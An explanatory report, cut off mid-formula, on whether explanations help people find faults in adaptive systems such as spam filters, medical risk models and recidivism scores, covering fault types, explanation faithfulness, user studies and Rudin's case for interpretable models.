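# Explainability and error detection: how explanations help users find faults in the decisions of adaptive systems, and when they do not

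## What is an adaptive system, and what counts as an error in its decisions?

Explainability is the ability of a computer system, or a tool attached to it, to explain the system's decisions or workings to a person. It matters most for adaptive systems, whose behaviour changes with data or experience, so that nobody wrote their current decision rules by hand. Examples include mail filters, product recommenders, credit models and AI assistants. These systems are sometimes wrong, and a common argument for explainability is that people who can see the reasons for a decision can find the faults in it. How far this is true depends partly on the kind of fault and who is looking for it.

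### Learned rules

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules. To block adverts for cheap watches, a programmer writes an instruction to block any message containing "cheap watches", and the program follows it until somebody edits it. If the program blocks the wrong message, the programmer can find the line responsible.

An adaptive system gets its rule from examples. The developers of a mail filter start with *training data*, a large stock of old messages that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". They describe each message by its *features*, which are measurable properties such as the words in it or the age of the sender's account. A learning procedure then adjusts a mathematical function, the *model*, until its outputs fit the labels as well as the procedure can make them. The model's output for a new message is a *prediction* that the message is or isn't spam, and the system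 acts on it by hiding the message or letting it through. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also use spam filtering as their example of learning from labelled data. They put ordinary software outside the EU's AI Act if it only carries out rules that people wrote. According to Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (2022), Gmail's features include the sender's internet address and domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated itself, and what users have done with earlier mail.

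Some models stop learning when their developers release them, while others keep learning in use and can treat the same message differently in June than in May. The European Commission reserves the word "adaptiveness" for the second kind, but "adaptive system" in the wider sense covers both, because both learned their rules from data. *Declutter and Defend* (Oquong, 2026) describes a current example of learning in use, the promotional-mail filter for Microsoft's Defender security product. When a user moves one newsletter back to the inbox, the filter changes where it puts all later mail from that sender. Microsoft (2026) expects to finish the worldwide rollout in February 2027.

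Spam filters vary greatly in how much they learn from their users. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) opened 102 accounts with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed them up for candidates' mailing lists before the 2020 US election. In four accounts at each service, they repeatedly moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox. After five rounds, Gmail sent about 5% of right-wing candidates' mail to spam, compared with 68% in untouched accounts. Outlook's spam rates fell by only 5 to 8 percentage points.

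None of those users could have looked up the rule. A system is a *black box* to people who can see what goes in and what comes out but not how the one leads to the other. Sometimes the cause is secrecy, because the company keeps the model to itself. Sometimes it is size. A large neural network, which is a model built from layers of simple connected calculations, can contain billions of adjustable numbers, and an engineer with access to every one of them may still be unable to say why it hid a particular message. Disclosure cures the first problem and does little for the second. (Researchers disagree about whether "interpretable" is the right word for a model that a person can read.)

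### A mail filter and an unpaid invoice

In an invented example, a mail filter learns from one user's corrections. Over the spring, the user receives a run of fake invoices from strangers and marks each one as junk. Each time, the filter slightly raises the weights of the features in that message. By June, the word "payment" adds 2 points to a message's spam score, and a sender who is not in the address book adds 1.5. The filter hides any message that scores above 3.

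Then a roofer who has just finished work on the user's house sends the bill. The roofer has never written to the user before, and the subject line is "Payment due". The message scores 3.5, the filter moves it to the junk folder, and the bill goes unpaid.

Neither feature alone would have been enough to stop the message. A note from the user's accountant about a payment scores 2 and gets through, as does a stranger's question about something else, which scores 1.5. What the filter learned from the spring's mail was reasonable, because payment requests from strangers are often fraudulent, although this one wasn't. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports on a single campaign of more than a million messages, in which criminals posed as company executives and told accounts departments to pay bills of nearly $50,000.

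In systems that hide things, users also see only some of the mistakes. A user who sees an advert that the filter should have hidden can correct the filter, but won't see an invoice that it wrongly hid. Most corrections therefore push the filter towards hiding more.

### Four kinds of fault

In the story, the filter learned a bad rule. But the bill could have ended up in the same folder for other reasons, and evidence that reveals one cause may not reveal the others.

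Suppose the roofer was in the address book, but the address book had failed to load. The fault is then a **wrong input**. With the right information, the message would have scored 2 and gone through under the same rule. To find this fault, somebody has to compare the information the filter received with the facts. The wrong input may also come from the user. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) sorts the situations in which people need an explanation from a system, and distinguishes "user fault" from "system error". In its example, a woman blames her printer because it keeps producing oversized pages, but her phone is still sending a paper setting from an earlier job.

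Wrong inputs can also get into the training. Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2009), in *Awareness, Training and Trust in Interaction with Adaptive Spam Filters*, watched 43 people deal with their mail at work. Some mistook the junk button for a delete button, and so trained their filters on legitimate mail labelled as spam. Others deliberately left borderline spam unmarked so as not to "confuse the filter", although it could have learned most from those examples. Of the people with an active adaptive filter, 29% did not know it was on, and would be unlikely to suspect that their own clicks had caused its errors.

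A **single wrong decision**, or *instance error*, can occur even when the inputs are right and the rule is about as good as it could be. For example, a real invoice and a fake one can have identical features, so no rule that uses only those features can tell them apart. Users discover an instance error by learning the truth about the case, as when the roofer telephones to ask about the money and the user searches the junk folder. This shows whether the filter was wrong in this case, but not whether it will do the same to the next roofer.

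A message filter has a **systematic fault** if a defect in what it has learned makes it wrong on a whole class of cases, such as first bills from new tradespeople that mention payment. Its overall accuracy can still be high. If 10 of a user's last 1,000 messages were bills of this kind, and the filter hid all 10 but handled the other 990 correctly, it was 99% accurate despite getting every one of those bills wrong. Evidence of a systematic fault must therefore come from how the filter handles that class. One can gather many similar messages and count the mistakes, or change a single feature of one bill, such as replacing "payment" with "amount owed", and see whether it now gets through.

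Real filters fail in this way. For two days in April 2025, a learned model in Microsoft's Exchange Online mail service marked legitimate messages as spam, particularly ones with links to the software company Adobe. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* quotes Microsoft's explanation that these messages resembled ones used in spam attacks. From 5 February 2026, Exchange Online also quarantined legitimate mail as phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money). Microsoft traced this to its changing criteria for suspicious links, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*.

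Outsiders can find a pattern of this sort without seeing the model. In accounts that Iqbal and colleagues left untouched, Gmail sent 68% of right-wing candidates' mail to spam and 8% of left-wing candidates' mail, while Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of left-wing mail to spam. Because the two sides may write different emails, the researchers matched messages on properties such as length, number of links and topic, and the gap at Gmail stayed above 40 percentage points. This is good evidence that Gmail treated the two groups differently in 2020, but weaker evidence of a fault, because the matching could not cover everything the filter used and it isn't obvious what the filter should have done.

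The last point brings in the **wrong goal**. Iqbal and colleagues note that researchers usually define spam as unsolicited mail, whereas Google counts anything the user does not want. The test accounts had signed up for the campaign mail, so none of it was spam on the first definition, but some of it might have been on Google's if enough real subscribers did not want it. *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026) reports that, under a policy exception Google has since planned, verified political committees can avoid the usual filtering from 8 September 2026 if they keep their spam rate below 0.3%.

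The invented filter could also have the wrong goal. Suppose its developers trained it to make as few mistakes as possible, counting every mistake equally. Training would then favour a rule that hides one real bill and two adverts (one mistake) over a rule that lets all three through (two mistakes), although most people would put up with two adverts to get the bill. The European Commission distinguishes a system's *objectives*, which are internal to it, from its *intended purpose*, the use its provider has in mind, and notes that the two may differ. Counting mistakes will not reveal a wrong goal, because the count relies on the measure in doubt. Finding one requires checking what the training rewarded, then asking the people concerned how much each kind of mistake matters to them. Participants who received mail from new clients told Cramer and colleagues that they could not risk any filter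 mistakes.

### Who is looking

Four kinds of people might look for these faults, and they have very different information. The *user* acts on the system's output, like the owner of the inbox in the example or a bank's loan officer who reads a credit score. The *person the decision is about* is the roofer or the loan applicant. The *developer* builds the system and can change it. The *auditor* examines it from outside, as Iqbal's team did.

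The user can often establish the truth about a single case but sees few cases. The roofer knows that the bill is genuine but may not know that a filter exists. Developers can run tests on millions of messages, though for most of them a label is their only evidence of whether the message was really spam. Auditors can look for patterns across groups, usually without access to the model.

Experts and end users need different explanations. Sadeghi and colleagues assign debugging and validation to experts, who examine a system's behaviour after the fact. An end user in the middle of a task needs an explanation of the current case before moving on. This report is mainly about users and the people affected by decisions, who bear the consequences of mistakes and can seldom inspect the model.

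### Explanation, trust and reliance

An *explanation* is an account of why a system made a decision or how the system works, given in words, numbers, pictures or some other form. For the hidden bill, it might be a line in the junk folder such as "Hidden because the message mentions payment and the sender is unknown."

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules collected from specialists. When MYCIN, an experimental program for diagnosing blood infections, asked a doctor a question, the doctor could type "why" and see the rule it was working on. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, reviewed 217 studies of explanations in systems that give advice. They observe that early explanations were often just the chain of rules the program had applied, which non-experts found hard to follow,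 so in many cases only the people debugging the system used them. Machine learning systems often have no such chain, so somebody has to construct the explanation another way. In 2025, for instance, Microsoft announced that a large language model, the kind of model behind AI assistants, would write explanations of why its mail security product had classed a submitted message as spam, phishing or clean.

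*Trust* is an attitude, the user's confidence that the system will decide well. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, and *overreliance* is accepting that output when it is wrong. A user who never opens the junk folder relies on the spam filter every day, and overrelies on it when it wrongly sends a roofer's bill there.

People who trust a system more do not always rely on it more. Cramer and colleagues compared people who let their filters label suspected spam, move it or delete it, and found no link between how much they trusted the filter and how much they let it do. Only four participants allowed deletion, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. But the interviews suggest there might not be a strong one, because how much people let a filter do seemed to depend largely on whose mail they stood to lose.

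## Why should seeing a system's reasons help a user find its mistakes?

Suppose the mail filter had labelled the roofer's bill "Hidden because the message mentions payment and the sender is unknown." A user reading this would remember the new roof, open the junk folder and pay the bill. The filter could not have corrected itself, because it had no data about the roof.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that people who know a subject can judge a model's prediction better when they see the reasons for it. The paper introduced LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an input counted for and against a model's decision. In one example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare these reasons with what they know about flu,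 then accept or reject the prediction.

This is a good argument, but it only works if five things are true:

1. The explanation reflects what actually produced the decision.
2. The user notices the explanation and understands it.
3. The user knows something relevant that the system does not.
4. Wrong decisions tend to come with explanations that look worse to the user than the explanations of right decisions.
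5. The user can act on the suspicion.

### When a premise is false

Suppose a spam filter hides a roofer's bill because the roofer's mail provider also serves many spammers. A separate program tells the user that the bill was hidden because it mentions payment, since most hidden messages do. The explanation looks sensible, but the user learns nothing about the actual fault. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates an explanation's *faithfulness* (how accurately it reflects what produced the decision) from its *plausibility* (whether it seems coherent to people) and its *utility* (whether it helps them achieve their goal). A plausible but unfaithful explanation can hide a failure and give users unwarranted confidence.

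Sometimes an explanation tool can't express the real reason. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", LIME can't show this by highlighting patches of the picture. In other cases, whoever supplies the explanation prefers to hide the real reason. In a blog post about a talk by the machine learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg, Jessica Hullman (2023) gives the example of a company that refuses somebody a loan. If applicants knew the real reason, they could change just enough about themselves to get the loan. Explanation tools often disagree about the same decision, so the company can pick an explanation that is defensible but uninformative.

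Explanations can be partly faithful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), AI models predicted how another model would answer altered versions of a question. Seeing that model's explanation of its original answer improved the predictions by about 5 percentage points for the strongest predictors and 11 to 12 for weaker ones, so the explanations carried some information about the model.

A faithful explanation may still be too long to understand, and making it easier to understand can make it less faithful. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveys research on how people explain things to each other and reports that they rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of many, and usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. If a filter adds up 300 features, an explanation of this kind would have to leave out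 nearly all of them, possibly including the faulty one.

The user also has to look at the explanation. According to Sadeghi and colleagues, people generally need an explanation when a system does something they did not expect. A user who doesn't know about a bill won't be surprised by its absence and has no reason to read the line in the junk folder.

Even a user who looks at the reasons may not be able to judge them without knowing the subject. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to check a program that sorts articles by topic. The program highlights "basketball" and files an article under sport. The alien learns that the program associates this string of symbols with sport, but can't tell whether the association is correct.

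They prove a general version of this. If a tool derives its explanations from the model alone, and the user knows nothing about the task, the explanations cannot help the user tell wrong decisions from right ones any better than the decisions alone would. The decision is already the model's best answer, so an explanation computed from the same model contains no further information about the truth, and the user has to supply it. But users can't run the model in their heads, so an explanation can show them that the weights for and against a decision nearly cancel. Knowing that it was a close call might give even a user with no knowledge of the task some reason for doubt.

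Suspecting a mistake is only useful to a user who can act on it. A loan applicant may read that the lender used last year's salary and know that the figure is out of date, but have no way to get the decision changed.

### How much should an odd explanation count?

Seeing a system's reasons can help a user find its mistakes if wrong decisions come with odd-looking explanations more often than right ones do. Suppose 20% of a filter's decisions are wrong, and the explanation looks odd to the user for 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 decisions, 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones would have odd explanations. A decision with an odd explanation would therefore have a 60% chance of being wrong (12 out of 20), compared with 20% for decisions overall.

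Now suppose 20 out of 100 decisions are wrong, and explanations look odd for 12% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. On average, 2.4 wrong decisions and 8 right ones will have odd explanations, so an odd explanation raises the chance of an error only from 20% to 2.4/10.4, or about 23%.

Both calculations use Bayes' rule:

P(wrong | odd) = P(odd | wrong) × P(wrong) / [P(odd | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(odd | right) × P(right)]

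Here P(wrong | odd) is the probability that a decision is wrong given that its explanation looks odd. The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of an error start at 1 to 4, and an odd explanation multiplies them by the share of wrong decisions with odd explanations divided by the share of right decisions with them. With shares of 60% and 10%, the ratio is 6 and the odds become 6 to 4. With 12% and 10%, the ratio is 1.2 and the odds become 1.2 to 4. If explanations looked odd for 90% of wrong decisions and 75% of right ones, the ratio would also be 1.2, so an odd explanation would be no better a sign of error than with 12% and 10%, even though nearly every wrong decision had one.

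How the user should respond depends largely on how strong the signal is. Suppose a user reverses every decision that has an odd explanation. With the strong signal, the user corrects 12 mistakes and creates 8, so the total falls from 20 in 100 to 16. With the weak signal, the user corrects 2.4 and creates 8, so the total rises to 25.6. An odd explanation then means a 23% chance of error, which might justify a quick look in the junk folder but not overruling the filter without looking.

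Some errors cannot be found from an explanation alone. If a real invoice and a fake one have identical features, any explanation computed from those features will be identical. The explanation can seem odd for the real invoice only if the user knows something the features don't include, such as who did the roof repair being billed.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud while they used an AI's advice to judge whether somebody earned more than $50,000, or which profession a biography described. One type of explanation showed two similar cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. Across both tasks, the AI had been wrong about both similar cases in 23 of the 78 judgements where its advice was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. Seeing two wrong predictions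 was therefore a very strong warning, although most errors came without it. The warning also relied on the true answers, which the model alone could not supply.

Another type of explanation gave each feature a weight. The weights for and against were closely balanced in 41 of the 78 judgements where the AI was wrong and 23 of the 130 where it was right, so close balance was about three times as common when the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong in 64% of the closely balanced judgements, compared with 37.5% of all judgements. But participants hardly ever noticed the balance, so most of them didn't benefit from it. These figures are rough because many participants judged the same small set of cases.

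An explanation can also look good whether or not the answer is right. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI models judged answers to questions. Adding a plausible explanation made them less likely to reject an answer, by about 11 percentage points for right answers and a similar amount for wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports the same pattern in people who saw a language model's reasoning.

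One possible remedy is to show users a score for how good each explanation is. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested several such scores on users of models that answer questions about images. A score is well *calibrated* if, for example, explanations scored at 80% are accurate about 80% of the time. Users made better decisions when the scores were better calibrated, and differences in calibration accounted for about 60% of the variation in users' accuracy.

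### Ways of catching the error

Users can catch an error most directly by judging that the system's reason is a bad one. Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish two grounds for this judgment. The first is that a feature is irrelevant. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical data set in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate with the diagnosis. A model could use the numbers to score well in testing and then fail on new patients, but an explanation that listed "patient ID" would reveal that it relied on them. The second is that the feature matters but the model uses it wrongly, as when a model treats more education as a sign that a defendant will reoffend.

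Users can misjudge a system's reasons. In one collection of real and fake hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake. The fakes came from crowd workers inventing stays at Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to give details such as the street or neighbourhood. A user who found this reason absurd and dismissed every decision based on it would reject good decisions.

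A user can spot a wrong input without judging the rule that uses it. If the address book has failed to load, "the sender is unknown" will look wrong to a user who saved the roofer's address last week, whether or not an unknown sender is a good reason for suspicion.

An explanation can also help the user check the answer itself. Suppose an AI assistant gives March as the end date of a contract and cites clause 12. The user can look up clause 12, and if the date there is May, the answer is wrong. This check can work even when the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that the assistant didn't really use clause 12 to produce its answer. Some researchers think explanations only help when users can check them in this way. People who already know the answer may not need an explanation. One participant in a study by Chen, Liao and colleagues overruled the AI's income estimate because they knew that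 some truck drivers are well paid.

Over several months, users may also learn where a system tends to fail. If it wrongly hides three bills and gives the reason "sender unknown" each time, the user can start checking other messages with that reason. To spot such a pattern, the user has to find out which decisions were wrong. Developers could help by publishing how often the system is right when it gives each reason. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest telling users, for example, that the model is right 90% of the time when it relies heavily on "Chicago".

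### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. A less accurate method produced readable rules, and one of them was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

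A model had learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule," writes Caruana (2017) in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals regarded asthmatics with pneumonia as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have withheld the treatment that was keeping asthmatics alive.

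Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive treatment. Caruana notes that an insurer predicting deaths would get better forecasts by leaving the pattern in. The pattern was a fault only because the hospital planned to use the forecasts to decide who got treatment.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They never saw the asthma rule in the networks, but reasoned that a network trained on the same data must have learned it too, and might have learned other dangerous patterns they didn't know about. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that weight by hand.

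Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the data sets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a newer kind of model that adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for some pairs of features, so that an expert can inspect each score as a graph and delete or redraw it. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the graphs also showed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had missed. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape, which exposed a problem with the model's inputs. The records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of zero and nobody a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because zero stood for "normal or not measured".

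### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues planted a fault in a model to see whether people would find it. They trained the model to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

They then showed ten of the model's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that had most influenced the prediction, and answered again.

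| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably account for much of this large change. But the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and nearly half the students had thought of snow unaided.

Both examples concern systematic faults. A person who sees the asthma rule or the highlighted snow learns that the model is unsafe in general, which is different from identifying individual wrong decisions. The people examining these models also had technical or medical training. Such training may not always be necessary, since Ribeiro and colleagues also found that crowd workers without machine learning expertise could use explanations to pick the better of two text classifiers.

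It may matter more that snow is easy to see and suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some classifiers relied on a planted cue, and the researchers warned only some participants about such cues. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), the typical rating of a faulty model was 4 without explanations. Among people who weren't warned, each of three kinds of explanation lowered this to 3, so they had doubts but didn't reject the model. Even among those who were warned, only one kind lowered it to 2, and that kind tested whether the model relied on a concept somebody had named in advance.

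In separate tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that tools that highlight parts of an image were poor at revealing a model's reliance on a blurred background. The tools also tended to highlight a hospital's tag on an X-ray when the model was not using it, which could lead a user to reject a sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation tools may reveal cues that nobody knew to look for. But it scores the tools themselves, so a person might still overlook what they reveal.

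## How does explainability differ from interpretability?

The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule by reading a model. The students who judged the wolf classifier never saw its workings and relied on pictures from a separate tool, LIME. Many researchers would call the pneumonia rules *interpretable* and say that LIME provided *explainability*, but others use the two words as synonyms or draw the line elsewhere. The difference matters for finding errors because a separate account of a model can be wrong, whereas a person who reads the model itself sees what made the decision.

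### Competing definitions

Miller equates interpretability with explainability, using both words for how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sees a "chasm" between them. For Rudin, an interpretable model has a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules, while an explanation, in the most common use of the word, is a second model that imitates a black box. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, makes a similar distinction. People understand an interpretable model "simply and only by considering the predictor in itself", while explainability covers methods for presenting information that is hidden in the model.

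Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, and found no agreed definition of explainability or interpretability. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, collected definitions in a table where nearly the same wording appears under different terms. For example, Biran and Cotton define interpretation as the degree to which an observer can understand "the cause of a decision", while Dam and colleagues define explanation as the degree to which an observer can understand "the reasons behind a decision".

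Both surveys then propose their own definitions, in which interpretability concerns the explanation instead of the model. Saeed and Omlin define explainability as giving an audience the insights it needs, and interpretability as how much sense those insights make to that audience. Palacio and colleagues define interpretation as assigning meaning to an explanation.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the US standards body's guide to managing the risks of AI, takes a related view. It says explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output, given the system's purpose. NIST adds that explainability can answer "how" a system made a decision and interpretability can answer "why". Miller, however, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. If a bank tells an applicant why its model refused a loan, NIST would say the bank had made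 the system more interpretable, while Rudin would say it had explained a black box.

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, is a more recent attempt at a common vocabulary. They acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and use "explainability" for anything that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. A readable model and a black box with a good explanation tool could both qualify. In a March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC also defined *intrinsic interpretability*, which a model has if people can understand its decision process from the model's own structure or content.

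### The working distinction

From here on, *interpretability* means how well a person can understand a model from its structure. *Explainability* still means the ability of a system, or a tool attached to it, to explain the system's decisions or workings. A system can have both. For example, a mail filter might have five readable rules and also show a line in the junk folder saying which of them applied.

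*Transparency*, a related term, is the availability of information about a system, whether or not anyone understands it. Publishing a large neural network makes it transparent but hardly interpretable. A company can also keep a short scoring rule secret, which leaves the rule interpretable in form but not transparent. Usage varies, and Leblanc uses "transparency" to mean understanding what each part of a model does.

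*Understandability* is how easily a particular person can make sense of a model or an explanation. Interpretability is the understandability of a model. An explanation can be easy to understand and still be false.

A *justification* gives grounds for thinking that a decision is good, but may not describe how the system reached it. For instance, a contract clause that an AI assistant cites may justify its answer even if the assistant never used the clause. Under the ISO/IEC draft, a justification counts as an explanation once it is in a form that people can understand. An explanation could therefore meet that definition without describing anything the system did, and people could then learn little from it about how the system will handle the next case.

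### A five-line rule and a neural network

Rudin gives an example of a scoring rule that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. A learning algorithm chose its features and points.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| A longer record of prior arrests | +1 more |
| Prior arrests under local ordinances | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
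| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total gives the risk of arrest: 12% for a score of −1, then 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% for scores of 0 to 4. These figures follow the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, or about 2.7.

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has a score of 2 and a risk of 73%. There is nothing more to know about how the rule produced that number. If one of the arrests belongs to somebody else with the same name, the score should have been 1 and the risk 50%, so the person can show that the input was wrong and how much the error mattered. A judge can also see that the rule leaves out how serious the latest crime was. But nobody can tell from the rule whether this person will be arrested.

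Suppose that a neural network with several hundred features gives the same person a risk of 73%, and a separate program reports that the two prior arrests were the main reason. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate procedure produces after the decision, rather than one that people read directly from the model. The network's forecast, the program's explanation, or both may be wrong.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
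|---|---|---|
| **Right decision** | The user sees the real reasons | A bad reason that played no part may lead the user to reject the decision |
| **Wrong decision** | The user has a chance to spot a bad reason | A sensible reason that played no part may hide the bad one |

If the reason given for a decision looks odd, the user can't easily tell whether the network or the explanation is wrong. Rudin points out that anyone trying to fix the system has to troubleshoot two models, the network and the one that explains it.

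### Faithfulness

Faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what actually produced the decision, is hard to measure when nobody can read the model. A common substitute is to build a simple imitation of the model and count how often the two give the same output. If f is the original model, g is the imitation and there are n cases, then

agreement = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / n

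Rudin argues that if the imitation is wrong a tenth of the time, users cannot trust its explanations, because they don't know which tenth is wrong. For error detection, it could be even worse than that. Suppose a network makes 10 mistakes in 100 decisions, and an imitation agrees with it 90 times. The 10 disagreements could be exactly the 10 mistakes, in which case the imitation describes the network well except where the user needs it. (A tool that warned users whenever the two disagreed would then be extremely useful, but a tool that only listed reasons would not be.)

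A model that imitates another can match all of its outputs and still not be faithful to it, because two models can compute the same outputs in different ways. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an imitation that uses race could match many of the model's predictions. The explanation for a prediction would then be that the person is black, although the original model never used race.

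Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear. If scores fall steeply with age among young people and then level off, a linear model will misjudge the effect of age and may attribute part of it to race. The formula is secret, so outsiders can't settle the question by reading it. Even if the formula leaves out race, COMPAS could still be unfair because, as Leblanc notes, other features can carry much of the same information.

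Explanation tools can also suggest a fault that doesn't exist, because they rely on approximations. SHAP, a popular tool, divides the credit for a prediction among the model's features. Leblanc reports that TreeSHAP, a faster version for models built from decision trees, can give credit to a feature that has no influence on the prediction. If that feature were an applicant's postcode, a user might reject a sound decision.

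Unfaithful explanations can hide faults too. Leblanc reproduces an example with two models trained to recognise handwritten digits, one with correct labels and one with random labels. The second model learned nothing useful, but *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that are supposed to have mattered most, looked similar for both. Anyone who saw the outline of a zero highlighted would probably think the model had learned what a zero looks like. According to Palacio and colleagues, people can also deliberately train networks that easily fool both LIME and SHAP.

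An explanation may also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that the dog is a Siberian husky and the other for the evidence that it is a flute. The two maps look essentially the same. A map like this may correctly show which pixels mattered, but it doesn't show how the network used them.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

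Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment, developers should stop explaining black boxes and build interpretable models instead. One argument is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use it instead.

This argument is convincing when an explanation is meant to stand in for a whole model, but less so for a claim about one decision, which can be incomplete and still true. For example, "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" is true if the model approves the same application with $1,000 less debt, and anyone who can run the model can check. Rudin's objection to relying on such statements is instead that they don't help people combine the model's output with facts it doesn't use.

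That objection is especially serious for a judge. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so judges are supposed to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Even those who do can't easily work out how far to adjust a score without seeing how it was calculated.

Complicated models also create more chances for input errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. The five-line rule needs only three facts (age, number of arrests and arrests under local ordinances), so the chance is about 3%. An input error could change the five-line rule's result more, but it would be much easier for the person concerned to spot.

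Interpretable models can also help developers improve their data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data, because the interpretation exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

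### Do interpretable models lose accuracy?

The most common objection to using a model simple enough to read is that it will make more mistakes. If so, a hospital might have to choose between a model whose errors doctors can find and one that makes fewer errors.

Rudin replies that this trade-off is often a myth. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for

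- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

An interpretable model was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The organisers of a 2018 competition to predict credit defaults asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well.

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect this. For many data sets, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate. Rudin calls these models a *Rashomon set* and argues that the larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. This is a good reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

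To find a short model, an algorithm such as CORELS looks for the model f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (size of f)

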